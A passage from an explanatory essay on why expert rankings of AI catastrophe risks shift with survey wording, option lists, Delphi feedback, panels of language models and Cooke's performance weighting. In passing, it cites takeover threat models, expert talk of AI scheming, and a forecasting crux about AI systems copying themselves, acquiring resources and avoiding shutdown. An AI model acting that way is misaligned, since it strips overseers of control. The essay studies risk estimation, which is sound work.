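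A pull of 0.3 would still matter. Splitting the 20% scenario would raise its total from 19% to 22.6%, an increase larger than the gap between the highest and lowest averages for the named scenarios. The list also favoured one kind of threat. Three of the six options described misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them a total of 50%, the same as if all six options had received equal shares. The respondent may have believed that, but with the same belief and the same pull, the answer would have been 42.5% if the survey had combined the three into one option out of four.

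### Equal shares in the 2025 panel

Saeri and colleagues instead asked experts how likely each of five levels of harm was from a given risk. An equal split would give each level 20%, and the highest figure for catastrophe was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. This match is again weak evidence that experts spread their points evenly, because an even spread would give an average severity of exactly 3, and the average for dangerous capabilities was 3.49. Panelists also disagreed most about how likely the most extreme outcomes were, so the 21.5% is partly an average of very high and very low answers.

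The pull would distort low probabilities more. An expert who believes that a risk has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe would report 7.4% with *w* at 0.3, and 11% with *w* at 0.5. The panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with cost-effective safety measures in place. A *w* of 0.25 would produce that 5% if the experts believed the chance was zero. They presumably did not all believe that, but the format makes it hard to distinguish a real 5% from a reluctance to leave a box nearly empty.

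Dividing the scale differently could change the figures too. Suppose the researchers had split "catastrophic" into two levels, one for up to 100 million deaths and one for more. With *w* at 0.5, an expert who believes the total chance of catastrophe is 10% would report 15% on the original scale but a combined 21.7% across the two new levels. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to the definitions of the levels could move a risk across the 10% mark. After they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe, their scale also had no level for a loss of $50 billion, which was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

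One of the 24 risks, that AI systems themselves might come to harm, hardly fitted the scale, because all ten areas of harm on it concerned people, their property or the environment. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left this risk out of their charts and warned readers not to take its low rating as a judgment that it is unimportant.

The question about top concerns didn't ask experts for percentages, so they couldn't spread them too evenly, but the list still influenced the order. "Disinformation and influence" was a top concern for 22.1% of the experts, and "loss of consensus reality" for 21.6%. Both are about people losing a shared, accurate picture of the world. If the list had combined them, between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts would have chosen the combined entry, depending on how many had picked both. Weapons and cyberattacks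 ranked first with 26.8%, but the combined entry would have overtaken it if 5% of the experts had picked loss of consensus reality without also picking disinformation.

The entry for weapons and cyberattacks, by contrast, had the advantage of being broad. It covers everything from a state's autonomous weapons to a lone hacker with a chatbot, and might not have ranked first if the list had separated weapons from hacking. Saeri and colleagues knew that broad categories hid such differences, but judged that narrower ones would have made an already long survey unmanageable.

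Better questionnaires may not remove these effects. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that people still anchored on the numbers available to them when the questionnaire was carefully designed. Carryover bias, the influence of one answer on the next, is a concern for any survey in which experts fill in the same five boxes for one risk after another.

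### Percentages or odds

The largest effect of wording on any estimate of catastrophe was found among the public. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X". It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction, 750,000 times lower than 5%, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

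The follow-up both asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of rare events, so it can't show which change mattered. People who answer in percentages may think only of numbers from 1 to 99, which makes 1% feel like the lowest respectable answer. Alternatively, the examples may have drawn people towards very small numbers, and the median did end up close to the odds of a newborn becoming president. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing some people the same rare events in percentages and others common events, such as a die landing on five, in odds.

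The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. The tournament's experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 1 in 25,000. The public's estimate of 1 in 15 million is 600 times lower, even though it covered every cause, including those.

The change of format hardly affected the size of the AI estimate relative to the estimate for all causes. The median for extinction caused by AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. A change of wording can therefore greatly distort estimates while leaving a comparison between them nearly intact. But this is only one comparison, between a whole and its part, so it doesn't show that a list of separate threats would keep its order.

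Grace and colleagues think a similar drop in estimates is possible among AI researchers, though they suggest that expertise and training with numbers might reduce it. They also note that the researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so a list of rare events seems unlikely to lower their estimates drastically. A member of the institute's staff made a similar argument about the tournament, where most experts had arrived with settled views. Even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, a 3% chance of extinction would become about 1 in 33,000.

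### What AI researchers say when the wording changes

AI researchers' answers depend on wording. The best evidence is the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which randomly gave people different versions of the same question. One question was about when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimated the chance of it by given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away.

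The combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years when researchers supplied the dates, and after 34 years when they supplied the probabilities. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found a difference in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. The combined forecast moved 13 years closer after the release of ChatGPT, which is less than the 17-year difference between the two versions.

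The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations was even larger. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines that can do every *task*, but only in 2116 for machines that can do every *occupation*. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. The difference was more than 60 years in all three surveys.

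Part of this gap may have a reasonable explanation. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some researchers may have counted an occupation as automated only once employers had replaced the workers, although the question was only about what was feasible. Before answering the question about occupations, researchers also forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they had just been thinking about one of the hardest cases.

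Experts' expectations about when AI will advance affect their rankings because some threats need more advanced AI than others. Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that AI systems powerful enough and able to plan well enough for his takeover scenario would be possible by 2070. An expert who has just been thinking about when AI will replace the last human surgeon might say 35%, which would reduce the probability of a takeover catastrophe from 5.1% to 2.8%. The same expert's estimate for an AI-aided biological attack might not change, because an attacker doesn't need AI that can perform surgery. This example is only illustrative, but a series of questions about jobs could move takeover down a ranking in this way even if none of them mentioned catastrophe.

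The survey's questions about extinction came close to testing the conjunction rule on AI researchers. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another asked for the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control future advanced AI systems. Under the rule, the second probability can't be higher than the first.

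| Cause of extinction or permanent loss of power | Researchers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The narrower question about control got higher answers. The medians exaggerate the difference because people tend to give round numbers, so a few answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. But the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction. By contrast, adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean slightly, as an extra condition should.

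Mentioning loss of control may have reminded researchers of a danger that the general question didn't bring to mind. Some may also have misread the narrower question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control AI, and a higher answer to that question would be coherent. Either way, anyone comparing the 10% with the 5% would conclude that the takeover scenario is more likely than all AI catastrophes combined.

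In another question, researchers divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact from high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" got an average of 9%, compared with 16.2% in a separate question about extinction alone. If anything, the 9% should have been the larger figure, because it was conditional on such machines existing and included other terrible outcomes. Support theory predicts this result, since the list of good and neutral impacts unpacked the alternatives to disaster. Partition dependence also predicts it, because an equal share is 20% with five options and 50% with a yes-or-no question.

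But the median was 5% on both questions, so the difference came from people with higher estimates. At least half of the researchers answered 5% or less to the yes-or-no question. By the formula, *w* is at most 0.1 for each of them, so they can't have felt much pull towards 50%. If partition dependence explains the difference between the averages, it must have affected a minority strongly and most people very little.

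Some changes of wording made little difference. AI Impacts asked researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave some of them a definition with an extra example about reducing bias in AI models. The two versions produced almost identical results across 1,329 answers. Opinions about priorities may be less sensitive to wording than estimates of probabilities or dates.

### Three scenarios for 2030

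A dispute in 2025 concerned both the list of options and the meaning of the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which it repeatedly asks experts for forecasts about AI. One of the first questions described three scenarios for the end of 2030, called "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, write a three-minute song as good as one from a record label, and use a robot to make a cup of coffee in some modern homes. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer.

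A critic objected online that even the slow scenario was very ambitious, so experts who expected less had no option to choose. Calling it "slow" and putting it at the bottom of the list could also suggest that nothing slower was worth considering. The objection to the missing option doesn't depend on how fast AI actually improves, because without that option the results can't show how many experts would have chosen it.

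One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario *best matched* the state of AI, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists had thought that the slow scenario had already happened. The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer, and that tired respondents give worse answers. This is a fair defence of the question, but not of how the institute reported the results. A reader who sees a 28% chance of the slow scenario will assume that the figure covers only the abilities described in that scenario, when it also includes a world in which AI stops improving altogether. The author agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching" and promised to add them.

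The critic's other, more serious objection was that LEAP had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when they looked back at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. The institute had nevertheless announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win the election. Suppose an expert is sure that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid. That expert should answer 30%, despite having no doubt about what will happen. Suppose another expert sees a 30% chance that progress will be so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and a 70% chance that nobody does. The average of that expert's possible results is also 30%, but the most likely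 result is 0%, and the question did not make clear which to give.

The author first defended the use of probabilities. The institute rewards experts for predicting what the panel will say because many questions about AI have no clear answer, and there is research behind the method. But other readers took up the objection, and by early December 2025 the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that rapid progress best matched what had happened. No expert had changed an answer, but the number no longer meant a 23% chance of AI curing cancer by 2030.

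The same author distinguished the phrasing of a question from people's difficulty with very small probabilities, and he thought this difficulty explained the public's answers of 5% and 1 in 15 million. He said that LEAP's surveys included tests of both and that the institute would publish the results. Such tests would be more informative than the public survey about how far experts' rankings depend on wording, especially if some of them compared several threats instead of measuring one.

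## What does the Delphi method correct, and what does it leave?

An expert who answers a survey alone may misread a question or forget a way that AI could cause a disaster, and nobody will point out the mistake. In a Delphi study, experts see the group's answers and reasons before answering again, so they can catch each other's mistakes. This could correct some of the biases that affect rankings of AI threats, but it could also spread them if the reasons are mostly compelling stories.

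### Seven experts and five questionnaires

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, of the American research institute RAND, described an early use of the method in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). They asked seven experts to take the view of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut American munitions production by a given amount. The experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, without debating the question face to face. Between questionnaires, Dalkey and Helmer passed on facts that an expert had asked for and considerations that an expert thought important. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and the last from 167 to 360.

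Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, outline how such a study runs today:

1. The experts receive the same briefing. Each one estimates the probability independently and writes down reasons.
2. A facilitator circulates a summary without names. It covers where the experts agree, where they disagree, and how those with unusual estimates defend them.
3. The experts revise their estimates or keep them, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle.

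The facilitator then combines the final answers, usually with a mean or a median.

Anonymity stops a famous professor's guess from counting for more than a junior researcher's, and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. Feedback spreads knowledge that only some of the panel had, and further rounds let everyone use it. Dalkey and Helmer also worried that the most persuasive speaker would sway the others in a meeting. Anonymity only partly solves that problem, because a well-written argument can persuade people who don't know who wrote it.

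The bomb estimates began a hundredfold apart and ended about twofold apart. But nobody ever learned the right number, so the agreement doesn't show that the final estimates were more accurate than the first. A panel ranking AI catastrophes has the same problem, because there is no known answer to check its ranking against.

### Is a Delphi panel more accurate?

The Delphi method has done fairly well on questions with known answers. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), by Gene Rowe and George Wright, reviews the experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and about equal in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured group methods.

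These are counts of studies, so they don't show how large the advantage was. Many of the studies also used students, who answered general-knowledge questions and saw little more than the group's median between rounds. Rowe and Wright thought that a study closer to the original design, with experts who exchange reasons, might do better. In their own 1996 experiment, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate.

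A later experiment found a smaller benefit. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi, and prediction markets* (2011), Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong had 227 people answer ten factual questions with percentages as answers. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two, and was also more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates.

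There is a reasonable case for preferring Delphi to a single round of answers, at least on questions of fact. Nobody knows whether the advantage carries over to AI catastrophes. Experts can often recognise a good reason when they read one about a factual question, but it is harder to recognise a good reason to expect an AI takeover.

### Letting the experts talk

Researchers in Australia developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified form of Delphi that brings back discussion. Experts first study the question and answer it privately, giving the lowest and highest plausible values before their best estimate, an order meant to discourage overconfidence. They then see one another's answers without names and discuss them directly, while a facilitator asks for counterexamples and makes sure everyone understands the question the same way. Each expert then gives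 a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

The IDEA protocol has only two rounds of estimates, and nobody has to agree. In a Delphi study, the experts' reasons pass through the facilitator in writing, while in IDEA the experts can question each other. They can therefore find out sooner when two people disagree only because they understood a word differently. But a confident speaker can again influence the others, even if the estimates stay private.

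Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 people, who forecast 14 events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual forecasts, and both improved when participants discussed their estimates and then made a second one. The reef forecasts are a better comparison for AI forecasts than general-knowledge questions are, because they concerned the future. But the reef's future resembled its past much more than a world with advanced AI might resemble ours.

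### What averaging cannot remove

Both methods end with an average, so it matters which errors an average removes. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind, experts' estimates are too high by *b*, a bias they all share. Each expert's error also varies around *b*, with variance *v*, and *r* is the correlation between two experts' errors. If *r* is 0, their remaining mistakes are independent, and if it is 1, they all make the same ones. The expected squared error of the average of *n* experts is

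b² + v(r + (1 − r)/n).

Only the part divided by *n* shrinks as the panel grows. Suppose the bias is 5 percentage points, individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 points (so *v* is 225), and the correlation between them is 0.2. With 10 experts, the expected squared error is 25 + 225 × 0.28, or 88. With 250 experts, it is 25 + 225 × 0.2032, or about 71, and it stays above 70 however large the panel is. The table gives the square roots, which are easier to read as typical errors.

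| Experts | Typical error if r = 0 | Typical error if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 points | 15.8 points |
| 10 | 6.9 points | 9.4 points |
| 250 | 5.1 points | 8.4 points |

With correlated errors, the first ten experts bring nearly all the improvement, and the next 240 reduce the typical error by only one point.

A larger panel can make a ranking worse. Suppose an AI-aided attack is 8% likely and an AI takeover 5%, but films have led experts to overrate takeover by five points on average, to 10%. Each expert's estimate of the gap between the two also has an independent random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of 10 experts will correctly rank the attack first about 34% of the time, because the random errors sometimes outweigh the bias. With 250 experts, the random errors mostly cancel out but the bias remains, so the average ranks the attack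 first only about 2% of the time.

Exchanging reasons can reduce *b*, which averaging can't do, if one expert knows a fact that undermines an assumption the others share and they accept it. This is the best argument for using Delphi over a simple average.

But an exchange can also make experts agree without making them more accurate. Suppose that ten experts read each other's comments, and the standard deviation of their individual errors falls from 15 points to 10. The correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.6, because they now rely on the same arguments. The spread of answers within the panel shrinks from about 13 points to 6, but the expected squared error of the average rises slightly, from 88 to 89 (25 + 100 × 0.64).

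### What the 2025 panel saw

Saeri and colleagues gave their experts much more feedback than a median: histograms of the panel's ratings, the panel's written reasons, and a language model's summaries of those reasons. When experts returned for a later round, their earlier answers were already filled in, which saved them time but also made keeping an answer easier than changing it.

The histograms showed everyone where the majority stood without naming individuals. An expert who disagreed with most of the panel could not be intimidated by a famous name, but could still feel pressure to conform.

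The summaries were another influence. One from the third round condensed twelve comments on AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. It begins with the concerned experts, including one who expected AI to complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours by 2030, enough for "sophisticated, sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". It then covers doubts about whether safety measures would work, and only then mentions experts who thought AI had no goals of its own.

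The expert who warned of cyberattacks had also written that better ways to control AI and detect scheming could possibly prevent the catastrophe. The summary includes the threat but leaves out this qualification. Anyone who opened the full comments could have found it, but the study does not report how many people did. One summary doesn't prove a general slant, but it shows how summarizing can keep a vivid detail and drop the condition attached to it.

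The comments also exposed misunderstandings about the severity scale. Catastrophic financial loss began at $100 billion over the five years, and some experts read this as $20 billion a year, a level they believed AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks had already passed. Another objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing economy. An expert who adds up ordinary losses and one who imagines a single disaster are answering different questions. Feedback can reveal this difference, but the organisers have to resolve it by clarifying the question. Answers from before and after the clarification are then no longer strictly comparable.

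### Did the reasons spread evidence or stories?

After reading the other comments, one expert reported changing their rating of competitive dynamics, the risk from a race to build AI, based on "the view that quite severe harm scenarios" result from competition. The examples were developers who cut corners on safety, come under pressure to release their systems, or unwisely continue with AI that improves itself.

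The comment connects a cause the expert already knew about to outcomes the expert already feared, but it adds no new fact about how often races lead to disasters. A resulting change in the expert's ranking could be a real correction if the expert had overlooked these routes to harm, as people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. It could also happen because a coherent story makes the outcomes seem more likely.

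The change might also come mostly from how experts classify disasters, because the categories on the list overlap. An expert who starts counting an AI-designed weapon under competition as well as under weapons will raise the rating for competition without believing that disasters are any more likely.

Other comments on the same risk come closer to evidence. One expert pointed to the car and chemical industries, where competition had pushed firms to sell products they knew to be harmful. Another argued that AI developers could restrain each other cheaply, for example through a jointly owned insurance company that sets safety standards. A third cited parents' testimony to the US Senate about a teenager who took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot. That case is relevant as well as vivid, because a single death is enough to put a harm above the two lowest levels of the scale,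 but it is very little evidence about the chance of a million deaths.

Not all experts moved towards the majority after the exchange. One raised the rating for schools' vulnerability to groups of interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable after agreeing with other comments. Another kept the view that every kind of organisation was highly vulnerable to false information, but acknowledged that this might not be the consensus. An expert on overreliance kept an earlier estimate but wondered how much of the expected benefit from safety measures, about five percentage points, reflected a preference for round numbers.

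These comments can't show how common each reaction was, because Saeri and colleagues published three to five excerpts for each risk and chose them partly for being concrete and clear. Those criteria favour comments that tell a good story as well as comments that give good evidence.

The published figures don't show how much the ranking changed after the experts read each other's reasons. The article reports the final ratings but not the changes between rounds, and MIT FutureTech's public chart, *Severity × Likelihood*, shows third-round data. A fair comparison between rounds would have to follow the same people throughout, because some experts dropped out, and their leaving could itself have changed the average.

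Even a complete record of the changes would not show whether evidence or persuasion caused them. To find out, researchers would need to give some experts the comments and others only the histograms. If the comments mainly spread evidence, the experts who read them should also answer related questions more accurately than the others, which researchers could check on questions whose answers soon become known.

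### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI

Saeri and colleagues suggest that an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, might resolve disputes that a Delphi study can't. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried this on the overall risk from AI.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views. The "concerned" group, all of them experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the danger by 2100. They did not have to reach a consensus.

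Neither group moved substantially towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

The skeptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the distant future than about this century. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore seems to concern how quickly AI could do such damage. The skeptics tended to expect change to be slow, as it usually has been, while the concerned group thought AI could break that pattern. Both groups had similar expectations for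 the next few years, which helps to explain why so few questions could settle their disagreement by 2030.

The lack of movement shows that a long exchange of reasons does not always bring people closer to agreement. The participants may still have reasoned well. The organisers had chosen them because they disagreed, many had held their views for years, and people who already know the main arguments have little reason to change their minds when they hear them again. But the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, so at least one group must be far from the truth.

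No method of averaging can resolve the disagreement between the two groups. The ordinary mean of their estimates is about 10%, and the geometric mean, which treats a doubling the same at any level, is about 1.5%. Choosing between these formulas would change the result more than the whole debate did. The project also concerned one overall probability, so it doesn't show whether such a debate would change how people rank takeover, misuse and a slow loss of human influence.

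### Panels of language models

Human panels are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz report that a three-round study typically takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Demand for risk estimates is also growing. AI companies that sign the EU's code of practice have to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code does not define that term.

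Lorenz and Fritz therefore replaced the experts with language models. Each simulated expert had a persona with a particular specialty, gave an estimate with reasons, and could revise the estimate after reading a summary written by another model.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the models on questions with known answers. They used three published benchmarks of how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. They hid one result at a time and had five simulated experts estimate it from the others. For the two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 (both since superseded), the estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining agents.

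The estimates depended on evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation within each kind of task fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. The models were worse at judging their own uncertainty, since the ranges they considered plausible contained the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases.

These tests used a single round without feedback. They show that the models could make good use of related results, but not that exchanging reasons made the estimates more accurate. The models estimating the hidden results could also see how similar agents had performed, but there are no similarly close cases for an AI takeover.

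Lorenz and Fritz then used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human experts, with two rounds of estimates as in the originals. The studies covered the use of AI to develop malicious software, a ransomware attack, and the effect of melting ice sheets on sea level. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities, and differed most on forecasts for the distant future and on open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. One persistent gap in the ransomware study came from an ambiguity about what the experts should assume had already happened. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the instructions, the simulated panels gave consistent estimates.

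Agreement between a panel of language models and a panel of experts is evidence that the models are accurate, but not proof, since experts can be wrong. It is even weaker evidence in a study of bias, because language models learn from what people write, including scientific papers, news stories and film plots. If experts overrate AI takeover by five points and the models have learned the same bias, the two panels will agree even though both are five points too high.

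Some evidence suggests that models can pick up such habits. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave an early language model the Linda problem, and it chose the feminist bank teller, as most people do. The model may only have learned the usual answer from the many texts that discuss the experiment. But human errors can also enter a model's judgment that way, and texts about AI catastrophe could have a similar effect without anyone noticing.

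Simulated experts are also less independent than their different personas make them appear. If five of them run on the same model and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their estimates reduces the error variance by only 8% and removes none of the shared bias. Mixing different models may help, but models trained on much the same text could still share many errors.

The main advantage of simulated panels for research on rankings is that experiments are easy to repeat. Researchers could present the same threat as a story and as a list of events, or split one option in two, and see whether the ranking changes. They would still have to repeat any promising test on human experts, who might not respond to the wording as simulated panels do.

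## Can Cooke's classical model find the experts to trust on AI catastrophe?

A Delphi panel's final average usually gives every expert the same weight, including those whose estimates are often wrong. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. The mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed the model in the 1980s, and analysts have since used it in hundreds of expert panels on topics such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. It is called "classical" because it draws on classical hypothesis testing, treating each expert as a hypothesis and measuring how well the data support it.

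### How the model sets the weights

Experts answer every question with three numbers. For a seed question such as "How many reports will a database of AI incidents add next month?", an expert might answer 20, 40 and 90. The expert sees a 5% chance that the true number is 20 or lower, a 50% chance that it is 40 or lower, and a 95% chance that it is 90 or lower. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given the probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

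Once the answers to N seed questions are in, the analyst works out what share of the true values fell in each interval. These four shares are the expert's hit rates, s. The gap between them and p is

I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s/p),

summed over the four intervals. It is zero if the hit rates match p exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert's hit rates will differ from p by chance. The model allows for this, as Cooke (2016) explains in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. If the true values fell into the intervals independently and with probabilities p, 2N·I would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as the expert's 2N·I.

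With 20 seed questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1, which give a gap of zero and a score of 1. An expert with five true values in each interval has hit rates of 0.25, so

I = 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45) = 0.511,

and 2N·I is 40 × 0.511, or 20.4. A chi-squared variable is that large only about 0.01% of the time, so the score is 0.0001. The true value should have fallen outside this expert's range about twice in 20 questions, and it did so ten times.

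| True values in each interval | 2N·I | Calibration score | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 | None, or ranges slightly too narrow |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 | Ranges too wide |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 | Ranges too narrow |
| 4, 12, 4, 0 | 11.5 | 0.009 | Estimates too high |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 | Ranges far too narrow |

Calibration alone can't separate an expert who knows a lot from one who knows little but is honest about it. The model therefore also scores information, which measures how concentrated an expert's answers are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and extends it a little at both ends, usually by 10%. If b is the share of this range that each of an expert's four intervals takes up, the score for that question is

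information = Σ p ln(p/b),

and the analyst averages it over the seed questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Halving the width roughly doubles the score. (For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, the analyst can use a logarithmic scale.)

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The theory behind the model requires a cut-off because experts then maximise their long-run expected score only by stating what they believe. It does not specify the level. Analysts usually try each possible level and keep the one whose combined forecast scores best on the seed questions. They then rescale the weights to add up to 1 and use them to average the experts' probability distributions.

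Three hypothetical experts have calibration scores of 0.62, 0.10 and 0.0001, and information scores of 0.55, 1.15 and 1.15. Without a cut-off, they get 75%, 25% and 0.03% of the weight. The third expert gives ranges as narrow as the second's but has practically no influence.

Moderate differences in calibration scores mean much less than the weights imply. By chance alone, about half of perfectly calibrated experts would score below 0.5, and 5% below 0.05. Yet an expert who scores 0.9 gets three times the weight of an equally informative expert who scores 0.3.

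### Does weighting beat a simple average?

In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and 2015, so there is room for weighting to help. But analysts choose the weights to do well on the seed questions, so success on those same questions is little evidence that it does.

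For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reanalyzed the 33 studies. They repeatedly set the weights using 80% of a study's seed questions and tested the combined forecast on the other 20%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, there would be a 0.1% chance of so many wins. On average, the performance-weighted forecasts scored 1.44 times as high as the equally weighted ones on calibration multiplied by information, compared with 3.36 times as high on the questions used to set the weights.

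The advantage came from narrower ranges. The weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score on new questions was only about three-quarters as high. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall may accept that trade, but it is less attractive for catastrophes, because a narrow range leaves out the extreme outcomes.

The weights also helped more when a panel included at least one well-calibrated expert. On panels whose best expert had a calibration score above 0.05, the weighted forecast scored 1.54 times as high as the unweighted one, compared with 1.14 times on the other panels.

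Colson and Cooke were responding to a long dispute. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen, who had earlier studied partition dependence with Craig Fox, asked whether the model rewards experts for honest answers to each question, and how well it performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. To answer the second question, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If they were no better than equal weights, they would still win at least that many 21% of the time.

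In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied that this test is biased against his model. Removing a question shifts weight from the experts who answered it well to those who answered it badly, and the reweighted experts then have to predict that same question. He later illustrated the problem with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their average is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the weighted chance of tails drops to 32%. The model then seems bad at predicting the result that was removed.

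Cooke instead took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, split each set in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of a result at least this good would be only 0.5%, though the comparisons are not quite independent because each study supplies two. His reply and the later cross-validation give good reason to think the weights improve forecasts of ordinary scientific quantities. His guarantee about honesty covers a long series of answers, not each answer separately.

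### Sea level in 2100

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues applied the model to forecasts that nobody can check for decades. They asked 22 specialists how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level by dates between 2050 and 2300. The experts also answered 16 seed questions about their field. One seed question in an earlier study of the same kind was how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps gained or lost in 2009–10.

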